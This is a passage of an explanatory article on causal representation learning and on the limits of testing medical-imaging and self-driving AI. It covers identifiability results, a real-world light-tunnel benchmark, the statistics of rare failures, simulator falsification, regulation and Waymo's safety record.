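Passive data and an intervention on Z₂ can't distinguish the two models. The intervention on Z₁ can, because it cuts the arrow from Z₂ in the connected model and changes nothing in the other.

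The recovery method uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. An intervention on one latent variable changes only one equation of the model, so the resulting change in the inverse has rank 1 (its rows are multiples of one another) if the variable has no causes, and rank 2 otherwise. In the example, the intervention on Z₂ changes every entry of the inverse by 3, which is a change of rank 1. In the connected model, the intervention on Z₁ changes the entries by −2, −2.5 and −3, which is a change of rank 2 because (−2)(−3) does not equal (−2.5)². The researcher can therefore tell that Z₁ has a cause and Z₂ does not. In a larger graph, the same test finds the variables with no causes, and the method continues from there.

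Hidden variables require more interventions than recorded ones. If all d variables are recorded, the worst case requires d − 1 interventions, so one is enough to determine the causal direction between two variables that share no hidden common cause. The linear result of Squires and colleagues also requires at least as many sensors as latent variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends it to cases with fewer sensors. One perfect intervention per latent variable is still enough, but the noise must be non-Gaussian, and covariances no longer contain enough information.

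### Curved mixing functions and softer interventions

The physics of an image is rarely linear. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth causal relations and any smooth mixing function, and they pay for this with more interventions. For any number of latent variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each one. The researcher must know which two datasets share a target, but not which variable the target is. The theorem also has these conditions:

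- The mixing function is invertible, free of noise and the same in every dataset.
- The researcher knows how many latent variables there are.
- The latent variables have no further hidden common causes, and their graph has no cycles.
- The data satisfy faithfulness, so no independence in them is a coincidence.
- Each intervention affects one variable only, and the ratio of the two distributions it is given rises or falls steadily, as exp(v₁ − ½) does.

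With only two latent variables, an observational dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, provided the ordinary and altered mechanisms aren't finely tuned to match.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-variable case on artificial systems whose outputs were pairs of numbers, not images. They fitted one model with the correct graph and intervention targets and several others with incorrect ones. For most systems, the correct model fitted held-out data best, and only its learned variables correlated almost perfectly with the true ones.

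Ng and colleagues drop the requirement of perfect interventions. Their environments may differ through soft interventions on several variables at once, and the researcher need not know which variables those are. They assume that each variable is a smooth function of its causes plus normal noise, and that many environments are available that differ in enough independent ways. For two variables joined by an arrow, their conditions require eight environments, while the two-variable theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues requires three. They recover the full graph but not always the separate variables. If heart size affects fluid and fluid affects nothing else, the learned "fluid" variable may be a mixture of fluid and heart size.

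### Intervening on many variables at once

With interventions on single variables, the number of datasets has to grow at least in step with the number of latent variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that it can grow with the logarithm instead if each environment intervenes on many variables together. An intervention in their model holds a variable constant. Their coverage condition says that for every two variables, some environment holds the first constant but not the second, and another does the reverse. Four environments are enough for six variables:

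| Environment | Held constant | Still varying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 2 | A, D, E | B, C, F |
| 3 | B, D, F | A, C, E |
| 4 | C, E, F | A, B, D |

A is the only variable that varies in both environment 3 and environment 4. The mixing function is linear, so each variable adds its own fixed pattern to the data, and the only pattern common to these two environments is A's. Every other variable can be isolated in the same way using another pair of environments. The researcher doesn't need this table in advance, because they can infer which variables were held constant in each environment from the amount of overlap between the environments.

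Finding the causal arrows between latent variables requires another kind of change. Lee and colleagues assume that the data come at two noise levels and that the ratio between the levels is different for every latent variable. They also require a mixing function that is linear and noise-free and keeps the variables' patterns distinct.

The next table counts the datasets each result needs, including passive ones. The count for Lee and colleagues includes both noise levels in every environment, as in their model.

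| Result | Mixing function | Interventions | 10 variables | 252 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | one perfect per variable | 11 | 253 |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | any smooth | two perfect per variable | 20 | 504 |
| Ng and colleagues | any smooth | soft, any targets | more than 21 | more than 505 |
| Lee and colleagues | linear | many variables held constant at once | 12 | 22 |

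The logarithm saves nothing for ten variables but a great deal for 252. In that case, each of the ten interventional environments holds an average of 126 variables constant. Lee and colleagues suggest gene-editing experiments that alter several genes at once as a suitable use. (Whether anyone can make such interventions in hospitals or on roads is a question for the next section.)

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data. Lee and colleagues also calculate how the error shrinks in finite samples. Their method finds every arrow with high probability if the weakest causal effect is larger than a multiple of

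√(d² log(pn) / n),

where n is the number of examples and p the number of sensors. Ignoring the logarithm, twice as many latent variables require about four times as much data, and so does an effect half as strong.

### When an identified model still mispredicts

Identifiability means that the available data and the assumptions leave only one answer, but that answer may still fail to predict what happens when someone acts. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) call a model interventionally valid if it predicts the right result for every action that counts as one of its interventions. Somebody has to decide which actions count, because the mathematics of causal models doesn't determine this.

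Jørgensen and colleagues use an invented dialogue to show the difficulty of deciding which actions count as interventions. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when the outcome agrees with her model, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that every model that fits the passive data is interventionally valid under this circular rule. They also prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements for matching actions to interventions lead back to the same rule, so a useful rule must drop at least one of them.

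One way out is to insist beforehand that each action changes a single variable, and to reject the model if the result doesn't fit. Their cholesterol example shows how a model can then fail. In a stylised population, LDL and HDL cholesterol are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and

heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

A researcher who records only total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, finds that each extra unit goes with an average of half a unit more heart disease. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease fits this observational data perfectly, and it predicts that raising total cholesterol by 1 will raise average heart disease by ½. But raising average LDL by 1 raises average heart disease by 2, while raising average HDL by 1 lowers it by 1. Both actions raise total cholesterol by the same amount, so no single prediction can be right for both.

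That model used a badly chosen variable, but a model that satisfies an identifiability theorem can fail too. Suppose a method has learned from single-variable experiments that each unit of heart size adds one unit of fluid. A new drug shrinks the heart by one unit but also makes the body retain two units of fluid by a separate route. Anyone who treats the drug as an intervention on heart size alone will predict one unit less fluid, but patients will have one unit more. The prediction is wrong even though the graph is correct and the experiments met every condition of the theorem, because those conditions cover the environments in the training data but not every action that people might take later.

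Jørgensen and colleagues therefore say that interventional validity requires assumptions about the whole set of possible actions. If every possible action changes only one latent variable, all the solutions that von Kügelgen and colleagues count as equivalent are interventionally valid. Different representations can also be valid for the same system, so a system need not have one true set of causal variables.

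A related problem is that two models can agree on every observed condition but disagree on a new one. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive an algebraic criterion for when agreement must extend to the new condition. The criterion depends on how each condition changes the log-probability of the latent variables relative to a reference condition. It still relies on the assumed class of models, so a developer would need to know something about how the new hospital differs before she could apply it.

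### Five known causes in a light tunnel

Researchers have tested most of these methods on synthetic data that satisfied the methods' own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests three methods on images from a physical device in which the researchers controlled the causes of the images. The device is a long chamber where a camera photographs light from a lamp through two rotating polarising filters. The five causes are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two filters. The researchers can intervene on any of them with just a computer command.

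The relation between causes and images is simple by the standards of the field. Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the LED settings, except where the image is overexposed. The filters dim the light in proportion to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant. This depends only on the difference between the two angles, but reflections from the filters' frames make it possible to recover each angle separately. Gamella and colleagues confirmed that the images contain the necessary information by training an ordinary supervised network, which reliably recovered all five causes from new images.

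Contrastive CRL, published by Buchholz and colleagues in 2023, assumes linear causal relations with Gaussian noise and one intervention per variable, but allows a nonlinear mixing function. Gamella and colleagues chose the five settings according to a causal model of this kind and collected 10,000 images in each of six environments, one observational and five interventional. They then repeated the test on similar but noise-free images that a simulator produced from the same settings.

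The main score is the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. A second score is the number of errors in the learned graph.

| | Real images | Noise-free simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.285 accounts for only about 8% of a variable's variation. Five variables form ten pairs, so a graph with 7.6 errors is nearly useless. The method also returned very different graphs from its five random starts. On simulated images, it recovered the variables fairly well but made two errors in the graph.

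Since the main difference between the two tests was noise, Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to it. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera's sensor, and the sensor adds further noise. Both effects depend on the filter angles, so the amount of noise varies between images. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method may have difficulty detecting interventions through this noise. All four theorems in the earlier table also assume noise-free mixing, which no medical scanner or car camera provides.

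Multiview CRL, published by Yao and colleagues in 2024, tries to recover the causes shared by several kinds of measurement. The camera image depends on all five causes, while a group of electrical and light sensors depends only on the three colours. From this pair, the method consistently recovered the colours, even though the sensor group broke one of its assumptions by giving similar readings for different settings. When the camera was paired with a sensor that measured a filter's angle almost perfectly, the part of the method that processed the sensor reading worked, but the part that processed the image did not pick up the angle, although a supervised network of the same design could. The results were about the same on simulated images, so noise can't be the main reason for the failure.

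CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues, 2022) learns from sequences with random interventions and is given the target of each one. Its theory also allows for noise. Gamella and colleagues used R² to measure how well each learned group of variables predicted its own cause (ideally 1) and the wrong causes (ideally 0). The average R² for the right causes was 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data. The largest R² for a wrong cause was 0.620 on real data and 0.636 on simulated data.

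### What the tunnel test can show

Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure is informative in this test, because a method that can't handle such a simple device will probably fail on more complex systems, while one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. They also point out that a computer chose the five settings according to an invented causal graph. The test can therefore check the methods' assumptions about the mixing function, but not whether real causes behave as the methods assume.

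The reason for failure is clear only for Contrastive CRL, which worked much better on the simulation. For the other two methods, Gamella and colleagues can't rule out an unsuitable network design or too little data, although they reproduced earlier results on synthetic data, searched over many settings and consulted the developers of Contrastive CRL and Multiview CRL. They skipped a step that the CITRIS developers had used to choose among trained models, because it required knowing the true causes. Small decisions about data preparation and network design drastically affected some of the methods, which would be a serious problem for a hospital that couldn't check the results against known causes.

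Gamella and colleagues wrote in the original conference abstract that all three methods failed to recover the causes. In the revised paper, they wrote that the methods did not consistently recover them, which better fits the success with the three colours. These failures don't contradict the theorems, which guarantee recovery only when their assumptions hold.

As of December 2026, no later method was known to score better on this task. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same light-tunnel data for an easier problem, estimating how the red LED affects a light sensor when both are recorded. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) starts from images and chooses its own interventions, but its scenes are simulated.

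*CausalVerse* (2025) is a benchmark of realistic computer-generated scenes that don't quite satisfy the methods' assumptions. According to *Causality meets reality*, an article from MBZUAI, a network trained directly on the true variables was nearly perfect on three of the scenes. As in the light tunnel, those images therefore contain the information the methods have to recover without labels.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports results that closely resemble the rotation problem. One training method reached an R² of 0.92, so its learned variables contained nearly all the information about the true ones. But its mean correlation was only 0.36, which suggests that most of the learned variables were still mixtures of the true ones. These scenes were also synthetic, because real datasets rarely record the true causes.

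## Why controlled interventions conflict with safety-critical use

A computer command could change any of the light tunnel's five causes. A hospital can't change the size of a patient's heart that way, and a car maker can't send a child into the road to test its car. Developers can safely edit scans and video frames to learn what a model's output depends on, but to learn what the disease or accident depends on, they would have to change something about patients or traffic. Testing a whole car raises the same difficulty because its actions affect the people around it.

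Relying on correlations instead of controlled interventions can make a product worse. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with invented probabilities for a car's camera system. The system detects brightly lit objects more reliably than dim ones, but only because the weather affects both the light and the camera's performance. By itself, more light makes detection slightly worse. An engineer who brightened every image because of the correlation would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while one who knew the causal effect would aim for medium brightness and lower it to 5.39%.

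### What stands in the way of an experiment

Some experiments would injure people. To learn whether an enlarged heart makes pneumonia more likely, a researcher would have to enlarge the hearts of randomly chosen patients. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of whether braking hard will avoid an accident. To test this on public roads, researchers would have to steer cars towards real hazards and randomly choose which ones brake hard. Doctors normally run randomised trials when they don't know which of two treatments is better for the patient, but that justification is missing when the variable being tested is itself an injury or a hazard. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, adds that even acceptable trials can be slow and expensive.

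Other variables are beyond anyone's control. Nobody can give a patient a tumour on demand, or remove one without changing anything else, because surgery leaves a scar that also shows on the scan. A test team can't make it rain over a city either. It can wait for wet days, but these also differ from dry days in traffic and light, so the comparison gives P(crash | rain) when the team wants P(crash | do(rain)). The team can, however, control whether the car drives at all. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule that keeps an automated car off the road when at least 10 millimetres of rain an hour falls at or below freezing. Such a rule avoids the dangerous condition, but someone has to know beforehand that it is dangerous.

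An experimenter must also think of a variable before she can set it. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through the X-rays that one department's images had black and white inverted, and until then nobody would have thought to randomise the inversion. In driving, Koopmann and colleagues mention black ice as something that may be missing from a simulator, and anyone who forgot to simulate it might also leave it out of a test plan. Random assignment balances unknown influences between the two arms of a trial, but it can't measure the effect of a variable that nobody thought to vary.

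Finally, conditions change after a product goes into use. A hospital may update its scanner software, or its doctors may start treating patients earlier, before the disease shows clearly on an X-ray. Koopmann and colleagues point out that models of traffic have to be updated to include new types of vehicle such as personal mobility devices, which include electric scooters. Developers also update their own models. Each change makes the situation somewhat different from the one tested in earlier trials, so someone has to argue that the results still apply.

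### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Dangerous situations are also rare and varied, which makes even harmless trials hard to complete in sufficient numbers. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

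0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

A convenient approximation is n ≈ 3/p. If the plan allows for one failure, the number rises to about 47,400.

That is enough for one set of conditions. Suppose five two-valued factors might matter to a car: day or night, wet or dry, roadworks or none, clear or worn lane markings, and a pedestrian or none. They form 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing each to the same standard takes 32 times as many trials, about 960,000, and a sixth factor would double that. Testers could cover every pair of values with only six well-chosen combinations, but they might miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions coincide.

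The same calculation applies to chest X-rays, where the factors include the scanner, the tag and the presence of a chest tube. To measure how often a model misses pneumonia, the developer can count only patients who have it. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study. At that rate, getting 29,956 cases for one combination of these factors would require about 2.5 million X-rays, all with reliable diagnoses.

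Rare combinations of hazards seldom occur in ordinary use. If each of five driving hazards is present in a tenth of situations, and they occur independently, all five coincide in one situation out of 100,000. A car would have to go through about 3 billion situations to meet all five together 30,000 times. A system that always failed when all five coincided would have a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 ordinary situations without failing.

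Koopmann and colleagues consider purely statistical validation infeasible for highly automated cars, and propose analysing classes of scenarios instead. They note that controlling some or most of the variables would help testers collect enough data on rare combinations. Camera drones that only film traffic, for example, might record very little driving in rain or strong wind. But testers cannot safely stage the most dangerous combinations with real people.

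Testing a model on edited inputs is practical even with these numbers, because a computer can process 960,000 edited scans quickly and cheaply, but the result is only as reliable as the edits.

### Substitutes and what each one assumes

A generative model can produce **counterfactual images**, such as the same chest X-ray with a larger heart or the same street with a pedestrian added. The developer has to assume that the generator changed only what she requested. Generators learn from ordinary records, where large hearts and fluid around the lungs often occur together, so a generator asked for a larger heart may also add fluid. If the diagnosis then changes, she won't know whether the heart or the fluid caused it.

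**Physical phantoms** are artificial bodies made for scanning. A technician can scan one with a plastic tumour inside, then remove the tumour and scan it again. Only the tumour changes between scans, which is impossible to arrange in a patient, and the images include the scanner's real noise. The car industry's equivalent is a test track where a soft dummy crosses in front of the car. Both methods assume that the model responds to the imitation as it would to the real thing. A track can also introduce its own cues. If the road is always empty except for the dummy, a car may stop reliably there and still miss a person on a crowded street.

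In a **natural experiment**, an outside event changes one variable for reasons unrelated to the patients or drivers concerned. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner because the lease has run out, and the share of patients that the model flags for pneumonia rises from 20% to 30%. At a neighbouring hospital that kept its scanner, the share rises from 20% to 22% over the same period. If the patients at both hospitals changed in the same way, the new scanner accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points. That assumption fails if something else changed at the same time, such as the first hospital opening a ward for the seriously ill. A city that repaints its lane markings on a fixed schedule allows a similar comparison for cars. However, the developer cannot choose which variable changes, and few natural experiments involve the rare and dangerous combinations of conditions.

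**Staged release** exposes more people only as evidence accumulates. A hospital may first run a model silently alongside its doctors, then show its results to a few of them, then use it more widely. A car may first drive with a safety driver, then alone in one district. This approach assumes that problems appear early, that someone notices them, and that later stages resemble earlier ones. A silent trial of a driving model also has the weakness of open-loop tests, because the model doesn't control what happens next. Each stage also covers a limited number of uses, so it can't rule out rare failures. After 30,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be close to 1 in 10,000, or about 100 failures per million uses.

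**Simulators** let a developer set anything the program represents, including hazards and fatal injuries, but the results apply to the real world only if the program responds to those settings as the world would. Koopmann and colleagues report that no widely applicable measure of a driving simulator's validity exists, let alone an agreed threshold for passing. They therefore want developers to build the causal model from real data first and then use simulation to test safety measures. As a partial check on the simulator, they suggest estimating the same causal effect from its data with different valid sets of adjustment variables. If the causal model is correct, the estimates should agree, so a disagreement probably means that something in the simulator is wrong.

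### Why records can refute a simulator but not confirm it

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) examine how far real-world records can test a digital twin, a simulator that predicts how a real system, such as a patient or a car, will respond to different actions. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same probabilities as the real ones.

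One of their examples is a simulator for a make of car whose brake pads wear out. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. The drivers know the state of their pads, but the records don't include it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 cars have new pads and 500 have old ones, and that hard braking would avoid a collision 95% of the time with new pads and 40% with old ones. In an emergency, 400 of the drivers with new pads brake hard, but only 20 of those with old pads do.

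The records then contain 420 cases of hard braking, of which 388, or 92%, ended well. If all 1,000 drivers had braked hard, 67.5% of the cases would have ended well. A simulator that ignores worn pads predicts 95%, so it matches the records much better than a correct simulator, which predicts 67.5%.

A sound test has to allow for the 580 drivers who didn't brake hard. If they had, all of them might have crashed or all might have stopped safely, so the success rate for the whole fleet could be anywhere from 38.8% to 96.8%. The same reasoning earlier bounded the effect of adding a tag to every scan. If we ignore chance variation, the records rule out a simulator that predicts 99%, but predictions of 95% and 67.5% are both consistent with them.

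Cornish and colleagues prove the general result that if there is any chance the people in the records acted differently from the plan under study, the records alone don't determine what would have happened under the plan, even with unlimited data. No test that uses only such records can therefore certify a simulator as interventionally correct. But if a simulator's prediction falls outside the range consistent with the records, the simulator is wrong, whatever the unrecorded factors are.

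The range becomes very wide for a sequence of treatments, because few patients receive exactly that sequence. Cornish and colleagues narrow it by considering only patients whose condition follows a particular course. A patient whose treatment departs from the sequence after two hours stays in the calculation if her condition had followed that course until then. The calculation gives her later outcome the worst possible value. The range is narrower if doctors usually keep to the sequence for patients on that course.

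They applied this method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test covered the first four hours of care, with 25 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs each hour. They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 bodily measurements and the rest to test them. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected hypotheses for ten of the 14 measurements. The table shows the four measurements with the most rejections and compares the new method with simpler bounds that ignore how each patient's condition developed.

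| Measurement | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with the simpler bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |

Where Pulse failed, its errors were consistently in one direction. For example, it underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. A developer can use this to improve the program, and a doctor can use it to decide which outputs to distrust. But the four measurements without rejections may also be wrong, since their errors could lie within the possible range.

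The study also includes a real case like the brake pad example. Cornish and colleagues compared Pulse's predictions of blood bicarbonate with the records for two groups of patients and treatments. The predictions were closer to the records for one group, but the causal test refuted those predictions and not the ones for the other group.

Developers can in principle use records to confirm a simulator's accuracy if the records include everything relevant that influenced the choice of action. A randomised trial guarantees this condition. It may also hold when the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next, which Cornish and colleagues consider reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering problems. Developers may therefore be able to validate a simulation of a car's suspension more convincingly than one of a patient or a pedestrian. Even then, the test applies only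 while conditions stay the same, so its result may no longer hold if hospitals change or new vehicles appear.

### What a randomised trial of a medical AI tool measures

A hospital can ethically randomise access to an AI tool if nobody yet knows whether it helps. Doctors see the tool's output for only half of the patients, chosen at random. The difference in outcomes between the two halves estimates the causal effect of giving doctors the tool, but it doesn't show which features the tool uses.

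Suppose a trial at the hospitals in the 98/95 example randomly assigns patients to the model that uses the tag or the one that uses only the lung sign, and doctors act on the models' predictions. The model that uses the tag will do better because it misses fewer patients with pneumonia. That result is correct for those hospitals, but the trial would not show that the same model would miss half of all pneumonia patients if the tag became random.

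A trial can also find no benefit from a model that correctly relies on the lungs alone, if doctors ignore its output or already recognise every case that it does. The trial may miss rare harms too, since a trial with 10,000 patients can't show that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000.

To find out whether the model uses the tag, the hospital would have to randomise the tag itself, which is safe as long as no doctor sees the model's output. In driving, a taxi company could randomly send either a driverless car or a human driver. That trial would measure the effect on crashes, but not whether the driverless car was copying its own recent motion, so a developer might reasonably want to test the model's features as well.

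### What regulators and standards ask for

None of the main rules and standards in these two fields requires a causal guarantee. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use sufficiently representative data, check it for biases, achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after it reaches the market. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers could do much of this work with the audits and group-by-group tests described in earlier sections. The Act does not require them to prove that a system uses only features with a stable causal relation to the answer.

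Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is non-binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends testing on data independent of the training data and reporting performance for different groups of patients. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to its model, including how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Such a plan covers updates to the model, but an unplanned change at a hospital can still undermine the evidence from testing.

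For cars, ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a low sun blinds a camera. According to Gansch and colleagues, it recommends structured methods for tracing how such hazards arise, together with statistics on how often the triggering conditions occur. Engineers therefore have to reason about causes, but they do so mostly through diagrams drawn by experts. Gansch and colleagues object that these simple methods often omit complex relations or neglect causal mechanisms. Traditional fault trees, for instance, treat their basic events as independent, even though heavy traffic makes it more likely that one vehicle will hide another. Gansch and colleagues propose using causal graphs instead, in which experts draw the arrows and data supply the probabilities. These graphs can represent such dependencies, but the causal conclusions still rest on the experts' arrows.

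ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the data, the model and the tests. Causal evidence could strengthen that argument, but the specification doesn't require it.

One official statement comes close to a causal requirement. Koopmann and colleagues quote a German ethics commission, which said in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". They read this as a causal question because it compares the harm that occurs with automated cars to the harm that would have occurred without them. Regulators could answer it without knowing which features the software uses, because it concerns the effect of the cars as a whole.

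### Waymo's record

The case for relying on outcomes is strongest when a product has a long record in the conditions where people use it. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
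|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. The improvement was greatest in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169.

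Waymo isn't a neutral source, and nobody randomly assigned trips to its cars or human drivers. The company adjusts the human figures to reflect where its cars drive most in each city, and it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of such crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably favours the human drivers.

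TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) offers some support, describing an independent study covering about 50 million miles in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

With Waymo's adjustments, human drivers have injury crashes at 5.6 times the rate of the company's cars. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, something the comparison left out, such as easier trips, would have to explain that entire difference. A modest bias could change the exact figure but would be unlikely to reverse the result. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the service causes fewer injuries than human drivers would on the same streets, and it does not require proof about which features the software uses.

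The record is less informative about rare events and new conditions. If a type of accident had never happened in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on its rate would still be about one in 90 million miles, assuming the conditions and the software stayed the same. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that Waymo's data come only from urban roads the company has already mapped. The human benchmarks exclude freeways.

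On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. In one incident on November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt in California that year.

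These accounts don't establish why the cars entered the closures. The software might have failed to detect the barriers, misjudged what they meant or relied on an outdated map, so the incidents are not evidence of a shortcut. They also don't contradict the injury figures, which compare driving on surface streets. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo will need evidence from freeway construction zones to show that it has corrected them, because its injury record on city streets doesn't measure how its cars drive in those zones.
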